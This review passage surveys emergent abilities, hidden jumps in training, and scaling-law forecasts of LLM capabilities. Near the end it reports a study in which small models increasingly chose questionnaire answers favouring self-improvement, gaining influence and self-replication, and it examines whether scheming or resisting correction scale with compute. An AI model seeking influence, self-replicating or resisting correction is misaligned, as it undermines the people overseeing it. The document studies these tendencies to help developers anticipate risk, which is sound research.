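*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" should mean. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviewed the dispute from the perspective of complexity science, where emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Fluids are an example, because one can predict their flow without tracking each molecule.

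On this definition, a sudden jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the last line, but its sudden success doesn't make it emergent. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence of new structure inside the network rather than a jump in its scores. Their definition is of limited use for judging warning time, because a dangerous ability that appears suddenly is a problem whether or not it counts as emergent.

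Another proposed explanation is that larger models get better at learning from the examples in a prompt. Abilities on many tasks could then seem to emerge independently when a single general skill had improved, perhaps predictably. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends removing the examples from the prompt before claiming that an ability has emerged. It also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones and using a continuous score.

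Schaeffer's side has the stronger case on long answers, where every part must be right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a threshold in the scoring can produce a jump even when the underlying quantity doesn't jump. In its tests on trained models, scores jumped on questions that needed several correct fields at once but rose gradually on questions with a single field. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes later work in which continuous scores also made performance on several standard benchmarks easier to predict from small models.

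Du's and Zhao's results show that the scoring explanation is incomplete. Some abilities stay at chance under a sensible continuous measure, and some differ sharply between models of the same size. Neither study found a large, useful ability that appeared at full strength after one small increase in compute, but none of this work rules that out.

Even if individual scores stay flat and then rise, testers might get some warning from the order in which abilities appear, since a skill that reliably comes just before a dangerous one could serve as a warning sign. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when skills first reached a score of 50% during training, and compared the order across 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score, and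 for one pair of models it was only 0.09.

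## How can a smooth loss curve hide abrupt changes inside a model?

Because loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, it can fall smoothly even if each prediction improves suddenly, as long as they improve at different times. A country's population similarly follows a smooth curve although every birth adds a whole person. Language models might learn skills one at a time, each of them suddenly. If they do, a smooth loss curve is no reason to expect a dangerous skill to develop gradually.

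### How separate skills add up to a power law

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models this idea mathematically. The paper assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. Continuing a numbered list might be one quantum, and knowing the capital of Peru another. The paper also assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that a well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first.

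They also assumed that a few quanta are useful very often and a great many are useful rarely. If *k* is a quantum's place in the order of usefulness, the share of tokens that need it is

$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}$$

where *α* is a positive constant. Now suppose that the average loss on a token is *b* if the model lacks the quantum it needs, and *a* if the model has it. A model with the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

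$$L_n = a + (b-a)\,(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + \dots) \approx a + \text{constant} \times n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the model still lacks. Adding up the tail of a power law gives another power law, so the reducible loss falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. If every quantum uses about the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta, so loss also follows a power law in model size.

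The arithmetic is easiest with *α* = 1, where the second quantum is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common:

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left (no quanta = 100%) | Share of that remainder removed by one more quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

After the first few quanta, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the loss to about a tenth, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each new quantum also lowers the loss by less than the one before, so someone watching the loss might notice the 11th quantum but would not notice the 1,001st. Yet on the tokens that depend on it, the 1,001st changes the model's predictions as completely as the first did. The curve gets smoother as the model improves, even though the learning is no more gradual.

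For language, the steps would be even smaller. Michaud's team measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With that value of *α*, the share of the remaining loss that each new quantum removes is about a twelfth of the share in the table.

In the model, rarer quanta also take longer to learn. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, one that is half as common needs twice as much text. Michaud and colleagues suggested that people could therefore forecast an ability from how often it helps to predict the training text. This would be hard for the abilities people worry about, because nobody knows how often being able to plan a cyberattack, for example, helps to predict text on the internet.

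### Does language work this way?

To test whether the mechanism could work, the team built a dataset of 500 puzzles, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each puzzle, the networks had to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. During training, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times for different puzzles, and the overall loss fell smoothly. But the team had designed the data to fit the theory, so the experiment shows only that the explanation is possible.

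The evidence from language is more mixed. The team measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They explained the gradual drops by suggesting that most tokens depend on several quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute with such curves, because a sudden improvement can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual one to many. They acknowledged that it might be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process. They also tested only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance.

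"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find the quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the model would adjust to predict them better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but a weak test of it.

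Other researchers also treat learning as the acquisition of separate skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "domino" model in which the network learns skills one after another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the original quantization model to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text, since model size and unique text both limit how many skills the model can learn.

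### Induction heads and grokking

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes the best-known sudden change in a language model, the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If an article has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

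Induction heads form within a short window early in training, when the model's ability to use its context also improves sharply. The change makes a visible bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that such a bump is unusual, because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens and a change such as learning arithmetic would have only a tiny effect on it.

Grokking is a different kind of sudden change. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on puzzles similar to arithmetic. The networks fitted the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Then, sometimes long afterwards, their accuracy on new ones rose from chance to perfect.

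To find out what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that it used trigonometry. They could then measure how well the network would have done at each point in training using only that method.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network memorised answers. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 it developed the trigonometric method, but the loss stayed flat on both training and new examples, so its answers alone would not have revealed this progress. The network suddenly succeeded on new examples only after that, as the training penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

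In grokking, the training loss is already low and the sudden improvement is on new examples. When induction heads form, the training loss itself drops. Large language model training is closer to the second case, because the models process much of their text only once and can't memorise it all first. But hidden progress doesn't require memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that were trained on their data only once and at first did badly on both old and new examples. They gradually built useful internal features without visibly performing better, then suddenly learned to do the whole task well.

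### Looking for hidden jumps

Induction heads show up in the loss curve, but most sudden changes would not. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to find them. A model's parameters move in many directions during training. POLCA selects the directions in which the loss surface curves most and estimates how much the loss on each token changed due to movement along each one. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

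The team tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carried 1. With POLCA, one group reached 97%. The average loss had flattened out by step 1,000, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

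That figure doesn't measure how sharp the changes were, because the team defined a breakthrough as the moment of greatest acceleration, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The individual curves are better evidence, and some of them turn sharply. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the team again found groups with sudden changes, this time for points of grammar such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

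Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested what causes such changes. They studied copies of Pythia models saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The tasks included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. For each task, they looked for when the right token became the model's top prediction.

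Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of a model and the next, so the jump is not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

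The team then took the last copy without the ability and the first copy with it. They ran the earlier copy but replaced one head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight the head gives to each earlier token, with the same head's pattern from the later copy. After trying every head, they picked the 16 that helped most and replaced their patterns together. This recovered most of the later copy's performance. The earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

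In artificial tasks where the researchers knew the right places, they could steer a model towards them during training. One task was to predict the next state of a row of 512 cells from simple local rules. Models made no progress on it in 10,000 steps, but with steering they began learning almost immediately. If a bottleneck like this holds back some dangerous skill, a change in training methods could remove the bottleneck, and the skill would arrive much sooner than expected from past training runs.

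The jumps in the Pythia experiment look cleaner than they might be in practice, for two reasons. First, the main results use only one prompt per task. Baherwani and colleagues found that models succeeded on different prompts for the same task at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Second, all the models were small and the skills were simple.

The random seed can affect which rule a model learns, as well as when it learns. Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 small models at a time to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a shortcut based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Models trained in the same way can therefore follow different rules in unfamiliar situations, which matters to testers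 trying to predict how a model will behave outside its training. The split in the team's MMLU results was not visible in overall training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 models.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) claims to find a sudden change in the text that a model writes. "Phase transition" is a physics term for a reorganisation such as water turning to steam. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around training steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed. The loss curve showed nothing unusual during this change.

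This is the weakest of the recent studies. The model always output the character with the highest predicted probability, so a tiny shift in probabilities could change the text abruptly. The study also counted the correct words in windows of 21 words and treated a falling ratio of variance to mean as separate evidence of reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, that ratio is 1 − *q*, so it would fall as the model learned to spell, however gradually.

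### Does a sudden skill mean sudden danger?

A skill lowers a model's average loss only as much as it helps predict the training text, which has little to do with how dangerous the skill is. Suppose a skill helps with one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.000005 nats, out of a total of about 2. A model could therefore suddenly learn a dangerous but rarely used skill while its loss curve stayed smooth.

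A model can learn individual skills abruptly without a sudden rise in its general capability. If it learns thousands of skills at different times, an ability that draws on many of them, as programming probably does, will improve gradually. According to Michaud and colleagues, an ability should jump only if it depends on a single skill, or "quantum", or on several that the model learns at nearly the same time. Their theory therefore implies that most of the jumps hidden by a smooth loss curve are small.

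The exception would be a skill that many others depend on. Induction heads are the clearest known case, since using the context helps with almost any text. They also made a visible bump in the loss. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests developers should be able to see a new skill in the loss if it immediately improves predictions across ordinary text. But they might miss a skill that barely improves next-token prediction but helps a lot with long tasks, such as noticing one's own mistakes. The experiments with copying, spelling, grammar and arithmetic did not show such a skill in a large model, but they did not rule one out either.

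Some evidence suggests that skills depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also argues that models acquire some abilities in sequence. But it describes learning after the early stage as mostly gradual refinement, which fits poorly with the idea that models learn through constant jumps.

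A dangerous ability that depends on several skills can appear suddenly even if general capability improves gradually. A model might have every skill it needs to break into a network except a mundane one, such as finding the relevant line in a very long log file. Once it learns that, the attack becomes possible. Testing each skill separately would give more warning than testing only the whole attack.

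The jump could also be quick in calendar time. The saved copies of Pythia are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, and the same fraction of a three-month run would be about 15 hours. A developer who tested the model once a week might not see the ability until it was fully formed.

### Could internal measurements give early warning?

In the clock arithmetic network, an internal measurement changed long before the network's answers did. If developers could find a similar measurement for dangerous abilities, they would have warning even of an ability that appears suddenly in tests.

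To detect an abrupt change inside a model, researchers would first need to know what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they typically work out a finished mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier stages of training. If no model has an ability yet, there is no finished mechanism to study. The first model to gain the ability could still help researchers watch for it in later models, if those models do it in the same way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) raised the concern that these measures might not work beyond one task and then adapted them to a broader family of mathematical puzzles, but researchers could not adapt them to a danger they had not thought of.

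POLCA avoids part of this problem because nobody has to name the skill beforehand. But people still have to work out what each group of tokens has in common, and the method finds changes after they have happened. It also needs frequent measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their addition model every 20 steps, and they expect that measuring large models this often may be infeasible.

To give warning, the measurement also has to change before the behaviour does, and so far the evidence that this happens comes mostly from artificial tasks. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures how much more attention a head pays to the correct earlier token than to the wrong one. In its small models, induction heads emerged when the loss dropped. In Pythia, the attention patterns and the ability changed between the same two saved copies of the model. Hong and Hong suggested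 that their statistics could serve as early warnings in larger models, but in their own experiment the misspellings peaked during the change, not before it.

The patching experiment comes closer to a usable test, since it showed that a model lacked only a few attention patterns it needed for an ability. But those patterns came from a later copy of the same model, which a developer doesn't have during training. Patterns from another model might work instead, although the differences between seeds make this uncertain.

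Finally, developers would need to know how often the alarm is wrong before relying on it to stop an expensive run. They would have to test it on abilities that later appeared and on others that never did, with several seeds and model sizes. Even a reliable alarm might leave little time. If it came with 5% of a three-month run left, the developer would have four or five days to decide what to do.

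## Can developers predict what the next model will be able to do?

A forecast of the next model's loss gives warning only if someone can also predict which abilities a model with that loss will have. Predicting abilities is harder than predicting loss, particularly for tasks on which performance stays at chance until the loss falls below some threshold.

### Two ways to forecast a test score

In the two-step method, researchers train a series of small models and extrapolate their loss to the compute of the planned model. They often measure this loss on the right answers to the test questions, not on general text. They then use existing models to fit a second curve, from loss to test score, which is usually S-shaped:

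$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the most a model can gain above that, *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which it has gained half of *a*, and *k* sets how steep the rise is. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that *b* is 25% and *a* is 75%, and that *k* is 10 and *L*<sub>0</sub> is 1. If a developer forecasts a loss of 1.0, the predicted score is 62.5%. The actual score would be 80% at a loss of 0.9 and 45% at a loss of 1.1, so a 10% error in the loss forecast changes the score by about 17 points. Above a loss of 1.5, every model scores within a point of guessing, so a developer with only such models can't tell where the rise will begin.

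The direct method skips the loss and fits the score to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *C* is training compute, *A* and *α* are constants fitted for each benchmark, and *Q* is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a model that starts at 4% goes to 20%, then 45%, 67% and 82% with each further tenfold increase.

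The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted both methods to the smaller training runs and used them to forecast the results of the larger ones. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better but still extrapolated worse. The team attributed this to errors in the first step growing in the second. The direct formula was less accurate on some tests, including the GSM8K mathematics problems, where it was off by 5.6 points.

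The Apple team fit the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Developers therefore can't use the method this way on a task where every small model still scores near chance.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, and the prediction closely matched the final loss.

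OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. This measure can show progress in weak models long before they become useful.

The forecast had significant gaps. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and said the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Very low pass rates were difficult or impossible to estimate, so the fit used only problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many tries. This excluded problems the small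 models never solved, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, a forecast from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $60, and he takes the bet and wins. The bet loses $39 on average, so the right answer is no. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that in the prompt's worked examples, all the good bets win and all the bad ones lose. A model can get those right by looking only at the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

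### The trouble with wrong answers

Some of the researchers who had traced sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring later investigated why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question correlated with compute.

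The probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, followed compute closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score depends on how the right option's probability compares with those of the wrong ones. When the right option's probability was measured as a share of the total for all the options offered, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of the questions.

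Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in to make sugar, and the options are carbon dioxide and oxygen. A small model gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 1% and "oxygen" 0.5%, with the rest going to other words. It gets the question right because it gives "carbon dioxide" the higher probability of the two options. A larger model has learned that the answer is probably a gas, and gives "carbon dioxide" 2% and "oxygen" 4%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues thought might be possible.

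Using the Brier score instead made little difference, although it had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results. A score can rise without a jump and still be hard to predict. The explanation applies only to tests with a fixed list of options, though, and many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network, don't have one.

Predictability also depends on how researchers pose the test questions. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared ways of posing MMLU questions to their models. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when they measured it on only the letter of the right option, and 61% when they measured it on the letter and the option's full text together. The best accuracy hardly changed.

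### How often do the forecasts fail?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or followed a steep curve that is difficult to extrapolate. The paper sorted the curves by shape and did not test forecasts at any particular distance.

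The 39% figure depends on how the experiments were run as well as on the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did. Better experiments may therefore reveal predictable trends on some of the tasks that now seem to lack them. But a developer can't assume beforehand that a dangerous ability will be predictable.

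The Apple result is compatible with this. Krajewski's team used one training method and mostly one mixture of data. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Their formula works when the training method and data mixture are fixed, but developers often change these between models.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's task scores, instead of using a fixed formula. The network learned from 144 training runs of other models. It uses a new model's scores from the first 20% of training, along with the model's predictions on individual tokens, to forecast the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss.

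The team put the model's true future loss into the S-shaped curve, so the 3.6-point error comes entirely from converting loss to score. The network also gives a range for each forecast. The true score should fall inside that range 80% of the time and did so 78% of the time, so a developer would have a fair idea of how far to trust the forecast.

Another approach measures progress on a task before the model can do it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives a model an expert's solution and measures how well it predicts each step. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still be able to predict the next step from the previous ones. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from these measurements were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the new forecasts were the most accurate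 of the three on only five benchmarks, and all the results come from the training run of a single 7-billion-parameter model.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not see the law when they tried only 4 or 16 training settings at each size, but it was accurate when they tried 256. They then fitted the law several times to separate samples of small models. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

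| Forecast | Reach beyond the fitted data | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times the compute | no figure given |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's pass rate on selected coding problems | at least 1,000 times the compute | no figure given |
| Krajewski and colleagues: 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points, depending on the comparison |
| Hu and colleagues: 66 tasks | up to 5 times the training so far, in the same run | 2.0 points |
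| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*: 10 benchmarks | 18 times the training so far, in the same run | 2.4 points |
| Lourie and colleagues: loss of small models | 8 times the parameters | not a test score |

The errors are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. The longest forecasts, for GPT-4, covered loss and a selected set of coding problems. Broader forecasts cover a much smaller increase in compute. Compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, a rate at which it increases 6.7 times in about 16 months. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a longer useful range on one benchmark where models write out their answers. Forecasts were useful if they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable if all the models had less.

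A forecast made partway through a training run also comes later than one based on smaller models. After the first 20% of a three-month run, about ten weeks of training remain. That is enough time to prepare tests or stop the run, but not to develop a new safety method.

### Do risky behaviours follow a curve?

Held's team also applied scaling laws to risk. They trained 255 small models, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each, and tested them on questions that Anthropic had designed to detect risky tendencies. For each type of risk, they measured the average probability that each model assigned to the risky answer.

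As compute increased, the models became more likely to choose answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, but mostly not answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction. With ten times the compute, the probability of a scheming answer changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the training data, and the probability of an answer that favoured resisting correction fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

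This is weak evidence that larger models won't scheme. All the averages were within a few points of the 50% a coin toss would give. The models were trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, and choosing an answer in a questionnaire is not the same as acting on it. The risk results also come from within the fitted range of compute, and the top of that range is about a six-thousandth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

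### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All these score forecasts require an existing test. The proxy method also requires expert solutions. Hu and colleagues' network could forecast scores on tasks it had not been trained on, but it still needed the new model's early scores on those tasks. A developer might forecast scores on 200 benchmarks to within two points and have no forecast for an ability that none of them measures.

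Measuring loss can partly solve this problem. Lourie and colleagues build on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when their loss is equal, including capabilities nobody could have named in advance. If so, after people have thoroughly examined one model, another with the same data and loss should have few unexpected capabilities. But this doesn't help with the first model to reach a new loss, and it fails when the data changes. Across 18 models from different families, the proxy study found a correlation of only 0.36 between the ranking by loss on web text and the ranking on difficult reasoning tests.

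Rare behaviours are hard to forecast even when people know what to look for. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million queries. A tester who tries 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of seeing this, but a service that handles 100 million queries a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover rare successes over repeated attempts. They fitted it to smaller models with up to 32 tries per HumanEval problem, and it predicted the results for larger models and more tries with an average error of 2.8 points.

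*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a method for forecasting rare failures. For each query in a small test, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it almost never did. They then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would rise with the number of queries, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer can use this method to anticipate rare failures before releasing a model it has already trained, but would have to measure the probabilities again for the next model.

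## Do small late reductions in loss buy large gains in capability?

Developers can usually forecast the next model's loss, and they usually expect it to be only slightly lower than the last model's. People disagree about how much such a small reduction affects capability. If the effect is large, a model with almost the same loss as its predecessor could be far more dangerous.

### The last bits

Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable. A model learns the commonest and simplest patterns first because they lower the loss most. It can then improve only by learning whatever those patterns fail to predict. Gwern gave rough figures for the stages, in bits per character:

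| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | As much as a person uses when predicting text |

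The later stages of training barely change the average loss. One of Gwern's examples is a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss of one bit on that choice, while a model that understands pronouns has almost none. Spread over the sentence, the difference is 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Gwern estimated that subtler errors, such as calling a character alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

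He compared this to the decisions people make. Most people handle everyday tasks about equally well, but one bad decision among millions can send somebody to prison.

Michaud and colleagues' theory that a model learns separate skills in order of usefulness partly supports Gwern. With the exponent they measured for language, if one model has ten times as many skills as another, the same small fall in loss gives it about twelve times as many new ones. But each new skill is only about a twelfth as useful for predicting text. Late reductions in loss therefore bring large gains in capability only if some rare skills are worth much more than their frequency suggests.

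Many of the rare things a model can memorise to lower its loss are trivial, such as the birthplaces of minor footballers. Gwern accepted that models might keep absorbing facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition", and worried that there might not be enough text to teach them to reason. He changed his mind after GPT-3, because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in a way that GPT-2 could not.

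Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% reduction would bring. However, the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. This correction slightly strengthens his argument, because the same gain in ability came with a smaller reduction in loss.

His claim about human-level loss has held up less well. He thought that a model that predicted text as well as people do, at about 0.7 bits per character, would have to understand everything people understand. Kimi-K2-Base has since reached 0.64 bits per byte on one collection of text (in English, a byte is roughly a character). Yet Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without writing out its working. The comparison is loose, because the human figure comes from different text and people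 also struggle to do long sums in their heads. But a model can match the average human loss by knowing more facts than people do while reasoning worse.

### A sliver too thin to reach

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the floor, and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities. But he doubted that models would get smarter fast enough for this to matter. He thought most of the important abilities might lie in a range of loss just above the floor, so narrow that researchers would need vastly more test text to distinguish an improvement from noise.

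A scaling law gives an idea of how far away such a sliver could be. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use

$$L(C) = 1.7 + \frac{1070}{C^{0.155}}$$

where *C* is training compute in operations and *L* is presumably in nats per token, as in the Hoffmann formula it is based on. If the important abilities appeared only within 0.0001 nats of the floor, a developer would need about 10⁴⁵ operations. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³. No plausible increase in computing power would close that gap, so scaling on ordinary text would never produce those abilities, even though it could in principle.

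nostalgebraist thought the tests could not clearly show that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, a model has to work out which task they illustrate and then do it, and larger models get better at both. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Much smaller models might therefore have already had these abilities, and scaling might mainly have made them easier to bring out.

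He predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, though within months he no longer endorsed everything in the post. Later models can do a great deal that GPT-2 could not. This doesn't settle how much lower loss improves capability, because developers also changed the training data and added new kinds of training.

### How close is the floor?

A small percentage drop in total loss can be a large percentage drop in the reducible loss, which is the part a model could still remove. If the floor is 1.69 nats, as in the Hoffmann formula, a fall from 1.89 to 1.79 cuts the total loss by about 5% but halves the reducible loss, from 0.20 to 0.10.

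The lower the reducible loss, the more text a perfect judge would need to tell whether it came from the model or from the real source. For a 5% chance of error, the formula in Gundlach and colleagues gives the average number of tokens needed as about 2.65 divided by the reducible loss. That is about 13 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.20 and about 26 at 0.10. Real readers would need many more, but halving the reducible loss would still let the model keep up its imitation for twice as long.

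This calculation depends on the floor. If the floor were 1.82, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, a loss of 1.79 would be impossible on that text. If it were 1.60, the same fall would remove only about a third of the reducible loss. Under the law above, halving the reducible loss takes about 87 times the compute, or just over three years of growth at a factor of four a year.

### Fewer errors, longer tasks

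A small improvement could also matter because long tasks give a model many chances to fail. As with the tokens of a long answer, if errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a probability *p*<sup>H</sup> of completing *H* steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this probability equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solve for the length:

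$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Errors per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

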